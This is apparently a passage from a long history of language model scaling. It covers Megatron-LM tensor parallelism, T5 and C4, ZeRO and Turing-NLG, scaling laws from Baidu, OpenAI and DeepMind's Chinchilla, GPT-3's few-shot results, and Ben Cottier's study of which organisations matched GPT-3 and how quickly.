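A small feed-forward network shows how it works. Suppose a token's vector is (1, 2). The network multiplies it by a grid A to expand it to four numbers, replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a grid B to shrink it back to two. (GPT-2 uses a smoother function than replacement with zero, but the method is the same.)

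| Row of A | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| second | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The rows of B are (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 2). On one GPU, the first step gives (3, −2, 2, 1), which becomes (3, 0, 2, 1). The second step gives 3 × (1, 0) + 0 × (2, 1) + 2 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 2) = (4, 4).

Now GPU 1 holds the first two columns of A and the first two rows of B, and GPU 2 holds the rest. GPU 1 computes (3, −2), turns it into (3, 0), and multiplies by its part of B to get (3, 0). GPU 2 computes (2, 1) and then (1, 4). The GPUs exchange (3, 0) and (1, 4) and add them, which gives (4, 4) again. Each GPU stores half the parameters and does half the arithmetic, and they communicate only once.

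The direction of the cut matters. If each GPU held one row of A, each would have only a partial sum for each of the four middle numbers. For the last number, GPU 1 would have −1 and GPU 2 would have 2. The true value is 1, but replacing negatives with zero before adding would give 2. The GPUs would therefore have to exchange partial sums for all four middle numbers first, and the middle vector is the longest one.

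Attention is easier to divide, because the heads already work separately. Each GPU takes some of the heads, and the GPUs combine the results through the final grid as before. A whole layer therefore needs two exchanges when the network makes its predictions and two more when the calculation runs in reverse during training.

The Nvidia team took the idea of dividing layers this way from Mesh-TensorFlow, but did not use Google's general-purpose software. They added a few communication steps to ordinary PyTorch code and needed no new compiler. They trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model that followed GPT-2's design on 512 GPUs, and a BERT-like model with 3.9 billion parameters.

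### T5: every task as text in, text out

Google's T5, the Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer, came out in October 2019. By then BERT had so many variants that it was hard to tell which changes had helped. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) set out to compare those changes under equal conditions rather than invent a new method. The team included Peter Liu, who had led the Wikipedia project.

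A fair comparison required one format for all tasks. BERT needs a different output layer for sorting reviews than for marking answers in a paragraph, and it cannot write translations. T5 takes in text and writes text for every task, and a few words at the start of the input specify the task. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", it should write "Das ist gut." To judge whether "I hate pigeons" implies "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity", it should write "entailment". Raffel and colleagues decided to count any irrelevant answer, such as "hamburger", as wrong, but their trained models never gave one. To fit sentence similarity scores from 1 to 5 into this format, they rounded each score to the nearest 0.2 and trained the network to write it as text, such as "2.6".

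#### The text and the blanks

The training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive that yields about 20 terabytes of web text a month, most of it menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish. Raffel and colleagues cleaned one month's worth with crude rules. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and had at least three words. They dropped pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with a curly bracket (usually a sign of computer code), and pages with a word from a public list of obscenities. When a run of three sentences appeared more than once, they kept one copy. These rules cut 6.1 terabytes of English text to about 750 gigabytes, compared with 40 gigabytes for GPT-2's training text. They named the result the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4.

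For pre-training they adapted BERT's blanks. From "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the program might hide "for inviting" and "last". The encoder receives "Thank you [blank 1] me to your party [blank 2] week", and the decoder must write "[blank 1] for inviting [blank 2] last", followed by a closing marker. One blank can cover several words, and the decoder writes only the blank markers and the missing words. In a text of 500 tokens with 15% hidden in runs of three, there are 25 blanks and 75 hidden tokens, so the decoder writes about 100 tokens instead of 500, which saves a good deal of computation.

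#### What the comparison found

Raffel and colleagues started from a baseline with 220 million parameters, whose encoder and decoder were each about the size of BERT Base. They then changed one thing at a time. The table shows some of their results after fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, the harder successor to the GLUE benchmark, and on the SQuAD reading test, scored here by exact matches.

| Version | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
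|---|---|---|
| Baseline: encoder and decoder, fills blanks, trained on C4 | 71.4 | 80.9 |
| Encoder and decoder use the same parameters | 70.7 | 80.6 |
| Decoder only, predicts the next word (GPT's method) | 56.5 | 53.8 |
| Decoder only, but every input word can draw on the whole input, fills blanks | 68.1 | 78.9 |
| Baseline network, trained to continue a text | 65.3 | 78.0 |
| Baseline network, trained to unscramble shuffled words | 58.5 | 67.6 |
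| Trained on web text without the cleaning rules | 68.0 | 78.8 |
| Trained on Wikipedia and books | 73.2 | 82.1 |
| No pre-training | 53.0 | 50.3 |

The researchers trained the baseline ten times from scratch, and its scores varied with a standard deviation of about 0.4 on SuperGLUE and 0.3 on SQuAD, so gaps of less than a point mean little.

GPT's method did far worse on both tests, probably because it reads text in only one direction, a limitation BERT was designed to avoid. The baseline had a slight advantage because it had twice as many parameters. But the two needed about the same amount of computation to run, since the encoder processes only the input and the decoder only the output, and the version with shared parameters, which had no size advantage, performed almost as well as the baseline.

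Pre-training models to fill in blanks worked better than the other pre-training tasks, and the details of the blanks made little difference. Hiding 10% or 25% of the words gave about the same results as hiding 15%.

Wikipedia and books scored higher than C4 almost entirely because of one SuperGLUE task, whose passages come largely from fiction and on which the score rose from 26 to 51. The drawback of a small collection is that long training has to repeat it. When Raffel and colleagues cut C4 down so that the network trained on every text 64 times, the scores stayed about the same. SuperGLUE fell to 64.8 at 1,024 repetitions and to 59.3 at 4,096, and they suspected that the network had begun to memorise the texts. They therefore needed the larger, messier C4 for very long runs.

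They also tested ways to save effort in fine-tuning. Training only small layers added to the model lowered scores by several points on SuperGLUE and by far more on translation. Training on all the tasks at once, without a separate fine-tuning stage, did worse than the baseline on most tests.

#### Four times the compute

Raffel and colleagues next imagined that someone had given them four times as much computing power, and asked how best to spend it.

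| Use of the extra compute | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | English to German (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no extra compute | 71.4 | 80.9 | 27.0 |
| Same network, four times as many steps | 74.7 | 82.5 | 27.1 |
| Same network, four times as much text per step | 74.6 | 82.5 | 27.1 |
| Network twice as large, twice as many steps | 77.2 | 84.2 | 27.5 |
| Network four times as large, same number of steps | 78.0 | 83.9 | 27.5 |
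| Four separate networks, predictions averaged | 71.7 | 83.1 | 28.1 |

Every method helped on some tasks, but using a larger network usually worked better than training the same one for longer. Training a network twice the size for twice as long worked about as well as training one four times the size. Averaging the outputs of four networks gave the best results on translation but barely helped on SuperGLUE.

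The scores don't account for the computation a model needs after training. A larger network needs more each time someone fine-tunes or runs it, whereas longer training adds computation only once. The experiment also tested only one increase in size, starting from a modest model. A few months later, OpenAI researchers used comparisons like this to derive formulas relating a model's size to its error.

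#### The 11-billion-parameter model

For the final models, Google combined the best choices and trained five sizes on about a trillion tokens each, some 30 times the baseline's amount. The SuperGLUE scores rose with every size:

| Parameters | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|
| 60 million | 63.3 |
| 220 million | 76.2 |
| 770 million | 82.3 |
| 3 billion | 86.4 |
| 11 billion | 88.9 |
| Previous best system (RoBERTa) | 84.6 |
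| People | 89.8 |

SuperGLUE's designers meant it to be beyond the systems of the day but manageable for most college-educated English speakers. Five months later, T5's average score was within a point of the human average. T5 beat people by a large margin on two reading tasks, which Raffel and colleagues thought might mean that the scoring favoured machines. On two other tasks, people scored 100% and T5 about 94%. One of these asks what a pronoun refers to, as in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence".

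T5 set new records on 18 of the 24 tasks in the study. It set none in translation, where the best systems used more elaborate training and text in other languages.

Most of the gain came from scale. Training the baseline on a trillion tokens raised its SuperGLUE score from 71.4 to 73.9, and the study's other improvements raised it to 75.6. Enlarging the network from 220 million to 11 billion parameters added nearly 13 points. Google then released the code, C4 and all the trained models, including the largest, before OpenAI had released the full GPT-2.

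### Turing-NLG and the memory problem

Microsoft announced Turing-NLG on 13 February 2020. It was a decoder, like GPT-2, and had 78 layers. It depended on a new memory-saving method in DeepSpeed, Microsoft's free software for training large networks.

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) began by explaining why nobody could train GPT-2 on a GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory, even though the model's parameters take up only 3 gigabytes at two bytes each. As in fine-tuning BERT, the corrections and running averages take up most of the space. Each parameter needs two bytes for itself, two for its correction, and 12 for its running averages and a more precise copy, so GPT-2 needs 24 gigabytes before any space for the intermediate results. Those can take another 60 gigabytes, or 8 if the GPU discards most of them and recomputes them when needed.

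When each GPU has a full copy of the network, it also has a full copy of all this extra material, and the copies are identical. ZeRO removes the duplication in three stages. Take a network of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, where every GPU would normally need 120 gigabytes:

1. Each GPU keeps the 12-byte material for only one sixty-fourth of the parameters. It updates that share and sends the new values to the others. The need falls to about 31 gigabytes.
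2. Each GPU also keeps only its share of the corrections, which brings the need down to about 17 gigabytes.
3. Each GPU keeps only its share of the parameters themselves and fetches the rest as it needs them. The need falls to about 2 gigabytes, but the GPUs exchange 50% more data.

ZeRO can work alongside Nvidia's method. With Megatron-LM alone, Microsoft would have needed 16 GPUs for each copy of Turing-NLG and 1,024 in all. Adding DeepSpeed reduced this to four GPUs per copy and 256 in all, and training took a third of the time. The combination mattered even more for larger models. When Rajbhandari and colleagues ran a 40-billion-parameter network across two machines with Megatron-LM alone, the GPUs worked at less than 5% of their top speed because they were waiting for one another. They calculated that all three stages of ZeRO would let a trillion-parameter model fit on 1,024 GPUs, though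 training it could take more than a year. The main limit would then have been the amount of arithmetic rather than memory.

Microsoft planned to use Turing-NLG in its own products to answer questions in full sentences and to summarise emails and Office documents. Labelled examples for these tasks were scarce and expensive. After training on a few thousand examples, Turing-NLG wrote better direct answers than an LSTM system that had trained repeatedly on the full set. Microsoft offered a private demonstration to a small group of academics and did not release the model.

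### Who would have scaled without OpenAI's example

The evidence is strongest for Google. It had used its own tools to train a Transformer larger than GPT-2 before GPT-2 appeared. Raffel and colleagues' T5 paper cites eight works for the idea that larger models trained on more text do better. Six predate GPT-2, and four came from Google. Raffel and colleagues credited GPT-2, a 2018 Salesforce benchmark and other projects for the idea of putting every task into a common text format, and one of the datasets they tried used GPT-2's Reddit filter. But they trained the final models on C4, rejected GPT's decoder-only design based on their own tests, and chose not to study tasks without fine-tuning. It is hard to see what T5 would have lacked without OpenAI, except perhaps some of the urgency. The paper cites GPT-2 among its recent evidence that scale beats careful engineering, and it does not explain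 how Google decided to pay for a run of that size.

GPT-2 was only part of Nvidia's reason for building larger models. Nvidia sells the chips used to train them, so it had a business interest in showing that huge networks work, and its engineers cited BERT alongside GPT-2 as the reason to build them. Nvidia would plausibly have trained its giant BERT without GPT-2, but its 8.3-billion-parameter decoder was a larger version of GPT-2.

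Turing-NLG is the weakest evidence that companies scaled up Transformers independently, because Microsoft cited BERT and GPT-2, used Nvidia's code and settings, and had been OpenAI's partner since 2019. Microsoft contributed ZeRO, which made training large models cheaper for others.

Models of around ten billion parameters therefore seem very likely to have appeared by 2020 even without OpenAI, with Google the most likely to build one. There is much less reason to think another company would have enlarged a plain decoder to see what it could do from a written prompt, as OpenAI was doing. Google's test results favored other designs, and Nvidia and Microsoft adopted the plain decoder after GPT-2.

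## Scaling laws and GPT-3

By early 2020, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had all found that larger Transformers did better, but none had published a way to predict how much better the next one would be. OpenAI published one in January 2020 and used it to plan GPT-3, a decoder ten times the size of Microsoft's Turing-NLG.

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of small training runs and then use to predict the result of a larger one. It usually has the form

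error = k × m<sup>−b</sup>

where m is the amount of data, parameters or compute, and the researchers choose k and b to match their measurements. Every tenfold increase in m then multiplies the error by the same number. Suppose a laboratory spends $100, $1,000 and $10,000 on three runs and gets errors of 4.00, 3.57 and 3.18 (invented numbers). Each error is about 0.89 times the one before, so the laboratory can expect an error of about 2.52 from a run that costs $1 million. It has spent $11,100 to learn this, and its managers can decide whether the result is worth the money before they commit it. The risk is that the pattern may stop somewhere beyond the runs they have measured.

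### Baidu's learning curves, 2017

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu made the first broad test of such laws for neural networks in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They used about 50 years of GPU time on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into portions, each about twice as large as the last, so that the largest had hundreds of times as much data as the smallest. For each portion they searched for the best-performing network size.

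The error followed a power law on every task. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents, assuming the law continues to hold.

| Task | Network | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise speech | LSTM-based | 0.299 | 10 times as much |
| Classify images | convolutional | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Translate German to English | LSTM with attention | 0.128 | 225 times |
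| Predict the next character | recurrent | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predict the next word | LSTM | 0.066 | 36,000 times |

The tasks use different measures of error, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but extra data clearly reduced error most slowly in language. Theory had suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the exponents they measured were so much smaller.

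A better network lowered the error without changing the exponent. As the data grew, LSTMs with two and four layers and a recurrent network of quite different design all improved at almost the same rate. Hestness and colleagues concluded that adding data and computing power gave predictable gains, while inventing new designs was risky. They suggested that developers use the curves to estimate how much computing power they would need to reach a target accuracy, and that chip makers use them to plan hardware. Their largest runs had run out of GPU memory, and the longest took six weeks.

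Others had seen the pattern before them. They cited a 2001 study of a billion-word text collection and Deep Speech 2, Baidu's 2016 speech recogniser, whose developers had measured power-law gains from extra data. Dario Amodei, who later led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI, was one of those developers, so he had already seen such a curve at a company with no safety mission.

The Baidu study included no Transformers and fitted error to the amount of data alone. In September 2019, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019), by a group based mainly at MIT, gave a formula that predicts error from network size and dataset size together. It showed on image and language tasks that the results of small training runs could predict those of large ones.

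### OpenAI's three laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues applied the method to decoder-only Transformers. Their networks ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, drawn from an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text. They fitted a separate law for each of three cases, according to which resource was limited. They measured error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token, averaged over the text.

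| In short supply | Fitted law | Error after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> / N)<sup>0.076</sup> | 84% of what it was |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> / D)<sup>0.095</sup> | 80% |
| Compute, C | (3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> / C)<sup>0.050</sup> | 89% |

The unit of compute in the third law is the petaflop/s-day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. A run of 10 units, roughly the scale of GPT-2, should have an error of (3.1 × 10<sup>7</sup>)<sup>0.050</sup>, or 2.37, and a run of 100 units an error of (3.1 × 10<sup>6</sup>)<sup>0.050</sup>, or 2.11. Ten times the compute cuts the error by 11%, and the probability the model typically assigns to the correct token rises from about 9% to about 12%.

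Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their scaling laws implied diminishing returns. But they had seen no sign that the laws would stop holding, and they argued that a smooth fall in error could hide sudden changes in what a model can do.

They also found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the error of GPT-2's 48-layer design. Error on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell at nearly the same rate as error on text like the training data.

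Kaplan and colleagues described Baidu's work as perhaps the closest to their own, and noted that the MIT group had fitted a similar formula. They added a scaling law for compute, which is what a laboratory pays for, and a rule for dividing it between a larger network and more text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a network about five times as large and only about twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Baidu's results had suggested the opposite, that data should grow faster than the network.

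Kaplan and colleagues expected the scaling laws to fail eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly. Two of the laws contradicted each other at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute, and the researchers thought the breaking point could be ten times higher or lower. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which was within the range where OpenAI's own researchers thought the trend might already have broken.

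### The size of GPT-3, and DeepMind's correction

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). It trained eight decoders, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and used the name GPT-3 mainly for the largest. That model had 96 layers of 96 attention heads, used vectors of 12,288 numbers and could process 2,048 tokens at once. Training it on 300 billion tokens took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion operations, or about 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, eight to ten times as much as T5.

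About 60% of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, which Google had also used for T5. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of it and trained a simple program to recognise pages that resembled better sources, such as Wikipedia and the pages Reddit users had linked to. It kept mostly those pages and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes. The rest of the training text came from the enlarged Reddit-based collection (22%), two collections of books (8% each) and Wikipedia (3%). OpenAI sampled the better sources out of proportion to their size, so training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the Common Crawl text.

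According to the GPT-3 paper's list of contributions, Kaplan and McCandlish first predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, and then used the scaling laws to guide its size and the amount of data. The GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters took about as much compute to train as Facebook's RoBERTa Large, but had almost eight times as many parameters and trained on less than a sixth as many tokens.

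DeepMind showed in 2022 that this balance was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and used three methods to find the best network for a given amount of compute. One method fitted this formula:

error = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

E is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger N means a smaller D. The best split is where a further shift either way would raise one penalty by more than it lowers the other. Under all three methods, the best N and D grow in about equal proportion as compute increases, so a developer with ten times the compute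 should make both about three times as large.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually reduce it towards zero by the end of a run, which lowers the error. Kaplan's team planned every run for about 130 billion tokens and used the error partway through to estimate what shorter training would achieve. The steps were still large at those points, so short runs looked worse than they would have if planned that way from the start. This made it seem better to use small computing budgets to train a tiny network for a long time, and the best size then appeared to rise steeply as budgets grew. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced the OpenAI result and found another cause in the warm-up, the period at the start of a run when the steps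 grow to full size. With a corrected warm-up, the exponent for network size was about 0.60, compared with the 0.73 reported by Kaplan and colleagues and the roughly 0.50 reported by DeepMind.

To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Score on MMLU |
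|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.6% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a set of exam questions, and took less compute to run. DeepMind's figures imply that OpenAI would have gotten the best results from GPT-3's compute by training a network of about 50 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. OpenAI used 300 billion tokens, which became a norm that DeepMind followed with Gopher.

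The main finding has held up better than one of the fits behind it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of DeepMind's data and found that the published constants for the formula above did not fit it well. Developers have since trained small models on far more than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers deliberately train small models for longer than DeepMind's rule recommends because the models are still cheap to run.

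### Learning from examples in the prompt

BERT and T5 needed fine-tuning for each new task, usually on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues did not change GPT-3's parameters and instead put the examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues. In one test, they moved letters from the end of a word to its beginning, turning "inevitably" into "lyinevitab". The prompt listed up to 100 of these puzzles, each followed by an equals sign and its solution, and ended with an unsolved one for GPT-3 to complete. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning when the prompt held many examples (usually 10 to 100), one-shot with a single example, and zero-shot with only an instruction.

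| Task (% correct) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a word with its letters moved round | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 | – |
| Guess the last word of a long passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0, previous best |
| Answer trivia questions from memory | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 50.1, fine-tuned T5 |
| Answer questions typed into Google, from memory | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 34.5, fine-tuned T5 |
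| Choose a sensible ending to a story | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6, best fine-tuned model; 95.6, people |
| Complete analogies from a college entrance test | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 57, average applicant |

The word puzzles are the best evidence that GPT-3 was learning a task from the prompt, because they rarely appear in ordinary text and the model could barely solve them without examples.

Arithmetic ability changed most with model size. GPT-3 answered every two-digit addition correctly, 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of two-digit sums right and nearly all other arithmetic wrong. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, since a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test. Scaling laws had predicted the smooth fall in error on ordinary text,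 but their formulas did not cover arithmetic, so none had predicted this jump.

GPT-3 did badly when it had to compare two sentences. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in both, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. It also could not spell words backwards. It was much better at imitating news articles. About 80 Americans read a mixture of real articles and ones by GPT-3, each about 200 words long, and correctly identified the source 52% of the time.

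A programming error left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, and OpenAI judged retraining too expensive. About 43% of the passages in the last-word prediction test overlapped with the training text. GPT-3 scored 86.0% on the rest, against 86.4% overall, so the overlap seems to have had little effect on that test.

### What OpenAI added

Little in GPT-3's design was new. The Transformer and its decoder-only form came from Google, as did early evidence that billion-parameter language models were worth building. The method of splitting words into fragments came from researchers at the University of Edinburgh, who had developed it for translation. Nvidia made the chips, and Microsoft supplied the computer cluster. Google and Nvidia had already shown how to divide each layer's calculations among GPUs, though OpenAI's engineers wrote their own code to do it. GPT-3's ability to learn without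 changing its parameters also had precedents. Brown and colleagues likened their method to one in a 2001 paper by Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, and two others, in which a recurrent network adapted to new examples through its memory alone.

GPT-3 drew on OpenAI's earlier work for GPT-2's design and use of prompts, the scaling laws, and a form of attention that saves computation by comparing each token only with nearby ones in some layers. Brown and colleagues listed recent improvements by other groups that they had left out, including BERT's use of context on both sides, and thought that adding some of them would very likely improve the results.

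The new elements of GPT-3 were its size, OpenAI's decision to pay for it, and the systematic study of few-shot prompts, which include examples of the task. GPT-2 had scored about 4% on a set of questions people had typed into Google, which gave other laboratories little reason to pursue prompting. Without the few-shot results, GPT-3 would have been an expensive language model that a fine-tuned T5 could beat on many tests.

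### Who believed in scale before GPT-3

Well before 2020, it was common to think that larger networks trained on more data perform better. Hestness and colleagues called this "widely believed" in December 2017, and Google's T5 team cited several papers supporting it in October 2019. Far fewer people publicly made the much stronger claim that a language model ten or a hundred times larger would be worth its price.

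Some prominent researchers argued against scaling. In April 2020, a month before GPT-3, *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) argued that a model cannot learn what language means from text alone, and needs to see, act and deal with people. Its twelve authors included Yoshua Bengio, who had helped to invent attention, Mirella Lapata of Edinburgh, whose group had used attention within a single text, and Angeliki Lazaridou of DeepMind. The paper noted that Turing-NLG was twice the size of Nvidia's model but only 1.5 points better at guessing the last word of a passage. It said that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward", a line that Brown and colleagues quoted in reply.

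GPT-3 was about ten times the size of Turing-NLG, or three and a half doublings, and scored eight points higher on the same test with no examples in the prompt. That is more than two points per doubling, so the gains had not slowed. In a revised version of their paper later that year, Bisk and colleagues conceded that further scaling would bring gains but maintained that these were shrinking quickly. They used GPT-3's zero-shot score of 76%, though it had reached 86% with examples. Their broader argument about meaning does not depend on this test.

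The clearest statements in favour of scaling came from OpenAI. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in January 2020 that their results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better". The GPT-3 paper names Ilya Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling language models, and thanks Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who both worked on AI safety, for early discussions of the subject. People worried about AI were therefore present when OpenAI decided to pursue scaling, but the acknowledgement does not show how much they influenced the decision.

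DeepMind had the money and skill to build a model like GPT-3. In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, written after ChatGPT came out, a former DeepMind researcher argued that in 2019 it was "in no way clear" that training on the whole internet would produce GPT-3's abilities. DeepMind preferred problems with a definite goal, such as Go or protein folding, and GPT-3 had no target by which to judge its success. The researcher also argued that laboratories that prized papers at leading academic venues were unlikely to spend heavily on work that reviewers would dismiss as engineering. This is one person's hindsight and may make the decision to build GPT-3 look bolder than it felt at the time, but it fits what the laboratories were publishing.

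*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities could come merely from a larger model and more data. Several now expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

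## Who followed GPT-3 and how long it took, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020 but did not release the trained parameters. Outsiders could send text to the model through an online service, but anyone who wanted to examine the parameters of a similar model had to train one. The time other organisations took to do this is only a rough measure of OpenAI's lead, because some of them might never have tried without GPT-3's example.

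Ben Cottier, the first author of the 2023 comparison of AI companies, had already tried to measure the lag in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), which he wrote while working at the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

### How the study worked

Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly between April and August 2022. It centered on case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, based on papers, code and announcements. Cottier also interviewed or emailed about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Only the teams behind Gopher, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B supplied much information directly, so Cottier filled many gaps with estimates. Most estimates come with a range that Cottier thought 90% likely to contain the true value, and some of these ranges span a factor of ten. In the notes to the accompanying database, Cottier warns that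 it is incomplete and that its sources are not always the most reliable.

The study defines a GPT-3-like model as a dense network trained to predict text using at least 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a third of what GPT-3 took. A dense network uses all its parameters on every token, so the definition excludes mixture-of-experts models. Cottier used compute as a stand-in for ability because developers tested their models on different benchmarks and in different languages. Anyone can estimate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on.

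The threshold excludes some models with many parameters. PanGu-alpha, from Huawei and several Chinese partners, had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but it trained on only about 40 billion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 207 billion × 40 billion, or 5 × 10<sup>22</sup>, operations, half the minimum. Cottier thought the model clearly weaker than GPT-3.

### The twelve followers

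Cottier's survey of models known by 1 September 2022 found twelve that met the definition, besides GPT-3. The finishing dates are mostly estimates.

| Finished training | Announced | Model | Organisation | Country | Parameters | Safety-motivated, narrow count | Safety-motivated, broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | UK | 280 billion | no | yes |
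| about May 2021 | May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | South Korea | 204 billion | no | no |
| about June 2021 | August 2021 | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Israel | 178 billion | no | no |
| about July 2021 | October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | US | 530 billion | no | no |
| about July 2021 | October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | China | 245 billion | no | no |
| by September 2021 | September 2021 | LaMDA-PT | Google | US | 137 billion | no | no |
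| about September 2021 | December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, with the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab | China | 260 billion | no | no |
| about November 2021 | April 2022 | PaLM | Google | US | 540 billion | no | no |
| by March 2022 | March 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | UK | 70 billion | no | yes |
| January 2022 | May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | US | 175 billion | no | no |
| July 2022 | July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience, organised by Hugging Face with French state agencies | France and others | 176 billion | no | no |
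| by August 2022 | August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | China | 130 billion | no | no |

Two of the twelve came from safety-motivated laboratories on the broad count, and none did on the narrow count. The survey has no entry for Anthropic, whose founders had built GPT-3 at OpenAI and may have matched it privately during 2021, so the narrow count could be missing a follower.

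The main result depends on which count is used. DeepMind finished training Gopher, the first model to beat GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. On the narrow count, DeepMind is an ordinary technology company, so such a company overtook OpenAI in that time.

On the broad count, Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, was the first follower without a safety mission, after twelve months. Cottier was only 50% confident that Naver's model equalled GPT-3. One database lists its training compute as 5.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, too little to qualify, but Naver's own parameter and token figures imply nearly 7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Megatron-Turing NLG was the first clearly better model from outside the safety-motivated group, after about fourteen months, but one of its makers, Microsoft, had supplied GPT-3's computer cluster. Google's PaLM was the first clearly better model from a company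 with no such tie to OpenAI, after about eighteen months.

Every developer on the list was either a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million, or a partnership that included such a company. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, tiny company or independent group had trained such a model alone. AI21 Labs, among the smallest developers, had raised about $34.5 million from investors and spent several million of it on one model.

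### Gopher and Geoffrey Irving's account

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, in a Google data centre in Georgia. It did not describe the model publicly until a year later, nineteen months after the GPT-3 paper and two months after Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG. Cottier thought DeepMind could have published nine months sooner. Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind withheld the code, data and parameters to limit the spread of things that could cause harm. Cottier guessed that it delayed publication for the same reason.

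OpenAI had also held the GPT-3 paper back for months, an OpenAI employee told Toby Shevlane, who wrote a 2022 thesis on how AI research spreads. Cottier's best guess was that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and could have published four months earlier than it did. If so, DeepMind finished training Gopher about fourteen months after OpenAI finished GPT-3. That is a better measure of the technical gap than the seven months DeepMind took after GPT-3 became public.

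DeepMind was already working on language models when GPT-3 was announced. Irving, one of the two safety researchers whom the GPT-3 team thanked for early discussions of scaling, had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019. He told Cottier that people who later worked on Gopher began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, "for the purpose of using them for communication and recursion-based alignment schemes". In such schemes, AI systems help judge work that people could not reliably judge alone, which requires the systems to handle language well. Irving said GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push".

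This is one participant's recollection, and Irving did not specify whether the push came from inside knowledge of GPT-3, the paper or the publicity that followed. It fits the other evidence fairly well. The Gopher paper credits GPT-3 as an inspiration. The former DeepMind researcher who wrote about the laboratory's failure to build GPT-3 before OpenAI did described an organisation that was not yet convinced, but a few people inside it could still have begun.

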